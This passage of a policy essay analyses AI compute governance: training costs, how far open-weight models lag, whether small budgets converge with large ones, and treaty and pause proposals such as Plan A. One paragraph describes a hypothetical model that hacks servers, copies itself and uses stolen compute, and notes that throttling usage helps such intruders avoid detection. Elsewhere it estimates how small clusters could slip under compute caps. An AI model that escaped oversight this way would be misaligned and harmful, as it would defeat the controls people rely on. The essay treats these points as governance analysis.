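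A leading developer also has to pay for much more than one training run. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Some of this money pays for serving customers. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models and about $2.7 billion on running them for users. Epoch AI treats the training figure as the cost of all Anthropic's research computing.

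Few developers can spend on that scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks five of the top frontier developers. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), some of the largest laboratories plan infrastructure that would cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they could raise alone. Its case study of Anthropic, however, concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. CNAS (2024), the think tank that published Scharre's report, had forecast this pattern of an oligopoly at the frontier and rapid spread of older capabilities.

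### Forecasts that the growth would stop

The reply that the frontier keeps moving would fail if frontier compute stopped growing. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, argued that frontier compute could not keep growing as fast as it was then. They started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year.

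Lohn and Musser calculated what it would cost to stay on that trend at Google's cloud prices. The largest training run would cost over $450 million at the end of 2021, more than the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would still pass GDP by May 2027, only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years. They also expected chip shortages and difficulty coordinating so many chips in one run.

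The trend did break. Had it continued, the largest run of July 2025 would have taken about 4.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 900 times as much as Grok 4. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later noted that the compute of the largest models grew more slowly in the early 2020s. But it still grew about fivefold a year, and Lohn and Musser had expected compute to keep growing. Their advice has held up less well than their forecast. They told policymakers to focus on attracting talented researchers rather than "simply outspending rivals on computing power", but the companies that have led since then have heavily outspent their rivals on it.

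A second warning, in early 2025, concerned pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Caputo argued that if pretraining had reached its limit, many more companies might build frontier models by other methods, and regulators could no longer find them by looking for the largest runs.

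Developers did turn to other methods, mainly reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many tests, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without reasoning. The compute behind frontier models also kept growing, so the spending figures do not show the many new frontier developers Caputo described.

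Growth in frontier training compute could still slow soon. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase since 2018 to longer training runs, and it thinks runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers would then need to add chips faster to maintain the same growth.

### What a GPT-4 costs now

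DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented example of a model reaching GPT-4's level with much less compute. Its training took 2.788 million H800-hours, which at 30% of peak speed is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. DeepSeek released it 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute needed fell about threefold a year. That agrees with Epoch AI's rule of thumb that better techniques and data make a model three times cheaper to develop each year. The true saving is probably larger, because DeepSeek-V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4.

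OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from August 2025, took even less compute to train. It used about as much as GPT-3, which Lohn and Musser put at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 cluster could do that in about 290,000 chip-hours. The model scores about 85% on MMLU, within two points of GPT-4, though one multiple-choice test can't establish that it matches GPT-4 at everything else.

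The table estimates the cost of each run from H100 rental prices around the time and compares it with a forecast. The forecast starts from $105 million for GPT-4 and applies Heim's 2023 rates, under which the cost of a given capability falls about 2.8-fold a year.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost of the final run | Forecast at Heim's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | $105 million | $105 million |
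| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | $8.5 million | $17 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $0.7 million | $8.5 million |

Because GPU rental prices have since risen, a training run of gpt-oss-20b's size would have cost about $1.2 million at Lambda's price in October 2026. Heim guessed in 2023 that someone with $100,000 could train a model like GPT-4 in 2030 or 2031. If costs fall from here at the rates he assumed, the $1.2 million run will cost $100,000 in early 2029.

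These figures leave out experiments and failed runs, and they come from developers with unusual advantages. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, it already had much stronger models. Covenant-72B, which anyone could help train over the internet, used 50% more compute than gpt-oss-20b but scored only 67% on MMLU. Some of the difference arises because gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers and Covenant-72B does not, but much of the rest presumably reflects better data and methods. An outsider with a million dollars in late 2026 could rent enough compute to train a GPT-4-class model and still fail to produce one.

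Compute on GPT-4's scale has also spread beyond the AI industry. Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP includes one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. A rough estimate puts its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aramco is a large company, but few people in 2023 would have named it among the companies a regulator had to watch.

The cost of using a model has fallen much faster than the cost of training one. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of performance on five benchmarks had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Such figures measure the cost of getting an answer from a model that somebody else has already paid to train. They don't show that anyone will soon be able to train a frontier model, although people sometimes quote them as evidence of this.

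### How far open-weight models trail

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can use it without having to train it themselves. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how soon these models match closed ones, which companies offer only as a service. For each major open-weight release since May 2024, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

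The lag is longer in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short, narrow tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from November 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

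| What was compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, general index, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, capabilities index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI's *Data Insights* |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |

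These lags are all measured against publicly released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores months earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag is probably longer.

It is hard to tell whether open-weight models are catching up. Raschka's figures show no clear trend: Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Ergo 175 days in December. AISI, however, found that the lag in cybersecurity, previously between six and ten months, had narrowed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the whole period with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects what models could do when it was designed. They say that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding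 tasks on which Anthropic built its business. If so, benchmark scores overstated the ability of the open-weight models of early 2025, and the practical gap has narrowed more than the scores suggest.

Open weights are of little use without the hardware to run them. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would take up 1.5 terabytes, the combined memory of 47 RTX 5090s. A person with a single gaming card has to use a much smaller model and wait longer for frontier capabilities. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models that fit on one top gaming card matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. That lag is short, but the estimate is more than a year old, and the leading open-weight models have grown a great deal since.

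### Why a short lag does not mean cheap training

The companies behind the leading open-weight models are not small, so a lag of three months does not show that small developers have nearly caught up with the leaders. Amazon, which trained Ergo, and Meta, which trained Llama 3.1 405B, are two of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026.

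The steady lag also suggests that the followers have been spending more. A developer with a fixed budget would fall further behind the leaders each year, as in the previous section's worked example. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the effective compute of frontier models grows 15-fold. A model three months behind the frontier then has about half the leading model's effective compute, and one six months behind has about a quarter. A developer with a small budget cannot reach half of the leader's effective compute without a shortcut.

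Distillation from a leading company's model is one such shortcut, so some of the followers' speed depends on the leaders' spending. The lag would probably lengthen if leading companies kept their best models private or blocked customers who collected answers in bulk.

Cheap training and released weights threaten compute governance in different ways. In the worked example, a leader that could spend a hundred times more than others kept a capability to itself for 4.4 years. In practice, leaders since 2024 have kept a capability to themselves for two to six months, because a rich competitor has trained a similar model and published it. Falling hardware costs contributed little to this. A government with authority over the competitor could have monitored the training run, because it used a large number of AI chips in ordinary data centres. Once the weights are public, though, the cost of training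 no longer keeps others from obtaining the capability.

### The case that small budgets catch up anyway

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues base their argument about diminishing returns on a comparison of two developers who each start with a training budget of $1,000. One spends the same amount every year. The other multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year, which is the historical fivefold annual growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold annual improvement in hardware. Both benefit equally from better hardware and from algorithms that improve 2.8-fold a year.

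Under the scaling law in the previous section, a model's loss falls towards a floor of 1.7 as effective compute grows. Let C₀ be the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, A = 1070 and α = 0.155. Let g be the yearly growth in efficiency, 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92, and let i be the yearly growth in the leader's budget. After t years the difference between the two losses is:

Gap = A × C₀^(−α) × (g^(−αt) − (g × i)^(−αt))

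Both terms in the bracket start at one and shrink towards zero, the leader's faster than the other's, so the gap peaks at:

t = ln[ln(g × i) / ln g] / (α ln i)

With these numbers the peak comes after 3.3 years. The table gives the loss of each developer's model above the floor.

| Year | Leader's budget | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
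| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7.2 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 19 |

By year 15 the leader spends $200 billion, but its advantage, measured by the gap in loss, is almost zero. Gundlach and colleagues start the comparison in about 2017, when $1,000 still bought a leading model. If it starts instead with GPT-2, which cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the leaders' advantage over developers with that budget would have peaked in the early to middle 2020s.

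The choice of scaling law affects when the peak occurs, but not the eventual convergence. An older version, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, delays the peak to about ten years.

Gundlach and colleagues checked whether models' actual scores were converging and found convergence mainly for people who use models. The gap in scores between the best model available and the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens shrank quickly. Their theory predicts this, since someone who runs models gains faster than someone who trains them. If the cost of running a model falls tenfold, a user can afford one ten times as large, which a developer would normally train with a hundred times as much compute. They had no good data on training costs, so they compared models with similar numbers of parameters instead. In that comparison the gap seemed to stay constant or widen, and they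 called the result inconclusive.

The best evidence for the theory concerns models that large companies trained and sold cheaply, and it does not yet show that developers with small budgets are catching up. The policy conclusions are broader than that evidence. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that regulators can target large companies while those companies still have a clear advantage. It adds that once that advantage is gone, governments may need to regulate data, algorithms and new research, because limits on computing hardware would not be enough.

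### Do small gains in loss matter?

Loss is an average over all the text a model tries to predict, so a tiny change in loss can accompany a large change in what the model can do. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Very little text contains sums, so learning to add barely changes a model's loss, but it makes the model much more useful.

The leader keeps its advantage on long tasks, mentioned in the previous section, because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. If a model fails each step with probability ε, and the failures are independent, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it can finish half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Fogelson and colleagues, who include the three researchers behind the earlier paper, argue that a model's error rate is roughly proportional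 to its loss above the floor. If they are right, the last column of the table shows how many times as long the leader's tasks can be as the small developer's. The ratio is about 7 after ten years and about 19 after 15 years, even though the gap in loss has been closing since year 3.3.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI. One checks the model's work every few hours, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always prefer the leader's model. AISI's results on GLM-5.2 fit this account, though one model is a small sample. The open-weight model was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

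Under the scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. A leader whose effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in the model, needs about 20 months for each halving.

### Does the shift to reasoning favour the rich?

The scaling law in *Meek Models* describes a model that learns to imitate human text. The model's error has a floor because even a perfect imitator cannot predict every word. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever worked. No fixed body of text limits what a model can learn this way, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result still applies.

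Reinforcement learning was cheap to copy at first. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, at what Epoch AI presumes was a fraction of the development cost. But the leaders were increasing their reinforcement learning compute so quickly that, in early 2025, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said they could sustain the pace for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. A developer with a small budget can't fully reproduce a method that needs all the compute a leading company has, though it can still train its own model on the finished model's answers.

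Having more compute to run models is a less certain advantage. A richer user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. Gundlach and colleagues assume that this extra compute substitutes for training compute and so has the same diminishing returns. Fogelson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for any single task. Test scores have a maximum, and although task length does not, the benefit of longer reasoning has so far diminished sharply on that measure too.

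A richer user can also give a model more tasks at once, even if extra computing on each task brings diminishing returns. A company running 1,000 copies of a model can investigate 1,000 software flaws in the time that a poorer rival running one copy investigates one. Fogelson and colleagues leave open how much this advantage is worth, but expect it to vary by industry. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A handful of companies own most of the chips, and therefore most of this capacity, regardless of who trained the models that run on it.

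## What happens once a dangerous capability becomes cheap to train?

The ability to run more copies of a model matters most when a capability is dangerous whoever holds it and more people can afford it every year. Growth at the frontier does not address this case. Governments can let such a capability spread and prepare defences against its misuse, or they can keep tightening controls on chips, and perhaps on research, so that it never becomes affordable for most people.

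### Stronger models as the defence

When Wiblin asked in June 2023 what would follow compute controls, Heim favoured relying on defence. He told Wiblin and Harris that stopping access forever was "a really high burden", but he expected the growth of frontier compute to provide a delay of some years, perhaps decades. By then, he hoped, governments and responsible companies would have the most capable models and could use them to protect everyone else. He left open whether a GPT-5 could defend against all the GPT-4s that other people would be running.

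Heim was optimistic partly because most people do not want to cause mass harm, just as most people who could buy a gun do not shoot anyone. He also said that governments would probably intervene if frontier models became very powerful, and that they could go on monitoring data centres. The comparison with guns is weak, however, for a capability that could kill thousands of people at once, because just one person among a million with access could cause that harm.

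Heim and Wiblin also discussed a model that breaks into servers, copies itself onto them and uses their computing power to find more security flaws. Heim expected data centres to notice because, by his estimate, they run their servers at 80% of capacity or more, so an intruder would slow down or displace somebody else's work. Criminals who mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers had the same problem, and some limited their programs to a fifth of the processor's capacity to avoid detection. Heim also wanted data centres to have an emergency off switch, though he admitted that no operator would welcome one.

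Wiblin found this future frightening even if the defence worked. Attacks by AI systems could be over before a human official understood what was happening, so the defending systems would need authority to shut down other systems on their own. Wiblin thought such a defence would need extremely careful testing, because few uses of AI could be more dangerous. Heim was not sure that it would need to be fully automatic, but agreed that society was not on course to prepare for this future.

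Pilz and colleagues suggested more ordinary defences, such as security tools that find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, or programs that detect disinformation. Large developers could offer these even after a performance ceiling had erased their lead in model quality, because they could still run more copies of a model, or run it faster.

### Where attack is easier

A better model helps a defender less when defence is much harder than attack. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave. Even a very capable one might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. The attacker needs one agent that works, while the defender has to find a treatment, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it in time.

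No general rule determines whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage. Pilz and colleagues cite a review by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how that balance changes in military conflicts as both sides invest more. The results varied widely, and some technologies, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues concluded that in biotechnology the spread of capable models might be an unacceptable risk even if the leaders kept their lead. Heim likewise told Wiblin that some kinds of attack give the attacker a very large advantage. These concessions matter because biological weapons are the usual example of a fixed capability that a regulator would want to contain.

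Cybersecurity looks more favourable to defenders, since a company that finds a flaw in its software can repair it for every user, but repairs take time. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that defenders might eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems but still face a period when AI can attack those not yet secured. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

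Events in 2026 suggest that this period could begin soon after a capability first appears. In the Astral Codex Ten essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander recounts that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism. The government allowed its return after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Anthropic chose not to release another model, Mythos, to the public. Heim had hoped for something similar, with responsible organisations holding the strongest models first. But Alexander expected open-weight models to match both within six to twelve months, and developers cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded.

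A well-funded company can publish a model with a dangerous capability long before people with small budgets could train one, so defenders may have months to prepare rather than the years Heim described.

### How falling costs wear down a control

A regime that tries to keep a capability from spreading can fail even if its rules stay the same. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, an American research organisation, models how this can happen. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find it worth acquiring as the cost falls. The regime has to restrain a growing number of actors beyond those it is willing to tolerate, and it fails if this eventually takes more effort than it can sustain.

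Suppose that ten actors would pay $100 million or more for a capability, and that each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of willing buyers by ten. If the cost of a given capability falls about 2.8-fold a year, as Heim's 2023 rates imply, the number of willing buyers grows as follows.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors for whom it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 |
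| 2.2 | $10 million | 100 |
| 4.4 | $1 million | 1,000 |
| 6.6 | $100,000 | 10,000 |

If the regime tolerates the original ten actors and can restrain 100 others, the number of actors exceeds its capacity a little over two years after the start. An export control that triples the cost for everyone outside the regime would delay the timeline in the table by about a year for them. It would deter actors for whom the capability was barely worth the original price, but not a government that values it at a hundred times that price.

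The regime lasts much longer if enforcement becomes cheaper. If the number of actors it can restrain doubles every year, the regime is not overwhelmed until about year 6.6. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. A rule that a few chipmakers apply to every chip is probably cheaper to extend than one that needs an inspector at every site. Sytsma finds that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so failure is not inevitable. But Sytsma thinks export controls and rules on cloud access can only delay the spread of a capability and may never contain it permanently.

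Sytsma advises using the time to protect the other inputs a person needs to turn the capability into harm, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common. For a biological weapon, they would include synthetic DNA, laboratory equipment and practical skill. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers' orders, whichever model helped write them.

This advice works best against engineered diseases, where Heim's is weakest. A stronger model may not find a cure, but a government can still restrict the materials needed to make the disease. Heim's advice works better against cyberattacks. An attacker needs little beyond a computer, an internet connection and an unrepaired flaw, so there is almost nothing to restrict, but defenders with better models can remove the flaws. Neither approach is certain to last. Synthetic DNA, like computing hardware, is far cheaper than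 it was twenty years ago, and AI models may replace some of the practical skill that would-be attackers now lack.

### Can governments keep the cost high?

Some people would rather prevent cheap training than adapt to it. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argued that prevention would eventually require a worldwide police state. The essay opposed an indefinite ban on advanced AI, and Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose such restrictions for more than ten years.

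Barnett started from the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of how much computation the human brain performs, and inferred that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP. Barnett put the 2023 cost of that much computation on the order of $1 million. This was somewhat optimistic, since it would have cost about $5 million at the rental price and efficiency used for the GPT-4 example in the first section. The inference from the brain is more speculative than the price, because it suggests what might be possible in principle but gives no method for achieving it.

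The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, according to Barnett. If an international ban made computer hardware ten times as expensive, progress in hardware alone would bring the price back to its old level in seven to ten years, because undoing a tenfold rise takes 3.3 halvings. Better algorithms would shorten this a great deal. Barnett cites Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that they halve the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. The table shows how long a tenfold rise in price would delay a given capability at these rates.

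| Progress that continues | Time until the capability is as cheap as before |
|---|---|
| Hardware and algorithms | about 2 years |
| Algorithms only | 2.5 years |
| Hardware only | 7–10 years |
| Neither | the price stays high |

Countries would also have strong reasons to break the ban. Barnett compared the problem to tax havens, which most governments would like to abolish but which survive because a country gains so much by attracting foreign money. A country that developed advanced AI while others held back might gain far more. Barnett concluded that only global policing could sustain a ban for more than a few decades, but admitted that this was uncertain because it depends on how well countries can cooperate. The policing would have to cover algorithmic research, much of which consists of small experiments and papers that anyone can post online, so it would suppress what most people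 regard as free speech.

On this account, a long ban would also be hard to lift safely. Computing power would keep accumulating during the ban, and developers could use all of it for frontier training at once when the ban ended. Governments that foresaw such a jump might keep extending the ban.

### Stopping the progress itself

Supporters of a long pause reply that the trends are not inevitable, since chips improve because a handful of companies spend enormous sums on them. A coalition strong enough to raise the price of hardware tenfold could probably also forbid ASML, TSMC and Nvidia to release anything better. This is a good answer to the hardware half of Barnett's argument, and the short supply chain makes it more plausible for chips than for most technologies. But halting hardware progress alone would add only about six months, as the table shows.

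The dispute is therefore about whether governments could slow algorithmic progress without a police state. Those who think they could point to nuclear weapons. Governments have discouraged research into cheaper ways of making them, and few scientists do such work privately. Under a similar policy for AI, the authorities would ignore most computer science but intervene if someone tried to publish a method that halved the cost of training. Proponents expect that large-scale investment would disappear and that independent researchers would make little progress without it.

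The details of the nuclear precedent are less reassuring. Physicists have worked since the 1970s on separating uranium isotopes with lasers, which might one day allow a small group to enrich uranium cheaply. Basic research on the necessary lasers appears to be legal everywhere, and people publish it freely. No cheap method has emerged, but this may be due more to physics than to regulation. AI research also attracts many more enthusiasts than bomb design does, and they can run small experiments on hardware they already own. Josephson's team and Davidson disagreed about how far small experiments can go without large ones, and the evidence does not settle the question.

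Supporters of a pause would also use the time to change the hardware. One proposal would require powerful AI chips to run only programs digitally signed by an approved authority. iPhones and game consoles already work this way, and most of their owners do not mind, but those owners can buy another device that runs anything they like. A legal requirement on all powerful chips would remove that alternative. One version of the rule would apply to every AI chip costing more than $1,000, which would include the RTX 5090 if regulators counted gaming cards as AI chips.

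Requiring signatures also raises a privacy problem, because whoever decides which programs to sign must know something about what each one does. A researcher who advised the US government on chip export controls spent months looking for a mechanism that would block only the most dangerous uses of a chip and keep the rest private, and concluded that probably none exists. A pause of several decades would leave more time to search, but a policy that depends on finding such a mechanism is risky.

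Governments could avoid part of this problem by controlling where the chips are. Heim described to Wiblin and Harris a "compute bank", in which a new agency would manage data centres around the world and decide who could use them. The idea is modelled on proposals for an international nuclear fuel bank. Its advantage is that customers could not tamper with the hardware, because they would never touch it, and the operator could reset a machine after each rental. Heim did not endorse the idea, and he warned that some controls on compute could enable a surveillance state.

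### Why thresholds drift apart

Lawmakers who rely on compute thresholds face the same choice when deciding how to adjust them. They have to raise a threshold as frontier compute grows if they want to cover only the most capable models, but lower it as algorithms improve if they want to keep covering a particular capability.

The two aims diverge quickly. The table starts from 10²⁶ FLOP and assumes that each year frontier compute grows fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds.

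| Year | Threshold that follows the frontier | Threshold that follows a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 4.1 × 10²³ |

The main laws so far use a fixed threshold for training compute, which serves neither aim for long. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set it at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Over time, a fixed threshold covers more unexceptional models and begins to miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to catch. For example, GPT-4 took more compute to train than the European threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, a better model, took less than a third of the threshold.

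Both California and the EU allow for adjustment. The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it if it judges the model equally capable. California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies the paperwork, which makes sense if the aim is to supervise the frontier, but those duties would not apply to a small company that cheaply trained a model with a dangerous older capability.

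If regulators kept lowering a compute threshold to track a fixed capability, it would soon cover a very large number of developers. At Lambda's October 2026 price for H100s, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $370 million, and a run of 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure in the last row of the table, costs about $1.5 million. If hardware price-performance kept rising by 49% a year, the smaller run would cost about $200,000 by the time the threshold had fallen that far. Many university departments and small companies could afford that, and a regulator would have to supervise all of them to find the few that posed a risk.

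*Keep the Future Human* (2023) recommends an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to lower the limit on computation as algorithms improve. The number of training runs to inspect would then depend on how quickly algorithms improved, which the agency would not control.

### A treaty that counts chips by the dozen

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows how far such controls might have to go. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10²⁴, both exceed it. They set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much compute a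 dangerous system would need.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Covenant-72B's organisers expected each participant to have at least one server with eight B200s, which is equivalent to about 18 H100s and would exceed this cap.

At 30% of their peak speed, 16 H100s could pass the 10²² FLOP mark in about 24 days, so someone could complete a run that required approval without using a monitored facility. The same chips would take almost seven years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the cap is much better at preventing the runs that the treaty bans outright. Linking 27 such clusters over the internet would cut that time to about 90 days if the slow connections caused no delay. In practice they would cause some delay, and each additional site would make discovery more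 likely.

Scher and colleagues also want to locate chips that are already in use. Those chips make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power, but an unregistered cluster large enough to produce a dangerous capability is just as dangerous however many chips others have. The coalition would search for chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

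Better algorithms would undermine the cap within a few years. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to a third of its size each year to give the same protection. The table converts the result into an equivalent number of RTX 5090 gaming cards, based on their 16-bit speed.

| Year | Largest unmonitored cluster, in H100s | The same in RTX 5090s |
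|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 75 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 |

After four years the limit would be about one top gaming card. The comparison ignores memory limits, which would still make large models hard to train on so few chips, so protection might decline more slowly than this suggests. It would still decline, and Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try.

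The treaty would therefore also prohibit some research. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the chip limits meaningful. A steady threefold gain in efficiency each year would at least give warning that the treaty was weakening. They worry more about sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little compute that the limits would not matter.

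They think governments could enforce such a ban without the general surveillance that Barnett predicted, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Governments could interview those people and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors could check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method in such a run would be evidence that someone had broken the rules.

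The small number of researchers is an advantage, but it may not last. More people will learn the skills if they are valuable, and AI systems can do part of the work. Scher and colleagues warn that a system able to automate AI research could find algorithms efficient enough to offset restrictions on hardware. They want the halt to begin before such a system exists, because the controls would otherwise have to cover running models as well as training them, which would be more invasive.

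### Plan A and ordinary computers

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026, recommends a looser arrangement called Plan A. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI chip factories, their customers and AI data centres would all have to register and submit to inspections. Eventually either government could halt work at any registered data centre.

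Alexander rejects the charge that the plan would create a surveillance state. He argues that American rules on addictive medicines already require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections, and that few people regard those rules as tyranny. He expects Plan A's controls to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computation falls by about 30% a year. Barnett's calculation therefore does little to weaken the case for the plan, because the controls rely on tracking chips rather than making them expensive. They would stop working only if hardware outside the register became good enough.

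Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take 5% to 10% of all such devices in the world, too many for anyone to assemble secretly. It adds that rapid economic growth could change this. If production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current level, Plan A suggests limiting production with tradable permits or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

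That estimate does not account for better algorithms. If the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, the same task would take 0.2% to 0.4% of the world's devices after three years. A limit on the number of devices cannot work for long under such a trend, so redesigning the chips would matter more. Nvidia's failed limit on cryptocurrency mining suggests that redesign would also be harder, especially since preventing a chip from training AI means blocking or greatly slowing arithmetic that is also useful for graphics and science.

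Plan A might even speed the trend up. It would require companies to publish their algorithms so that no single company or country could gain too much power, whereas the treaty by Scher and colleagues would suppress research on better algorithms. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but anyone with enough compute could follow the published methods. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that even a well-prepared illegal project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the agreement. With published algorithms improving threefold a year, the project could make up for that shortage in just over three years and match what those laboratories could do when the agreement began. It would still have to avoid detection all that time, which the planners think would be difficult.
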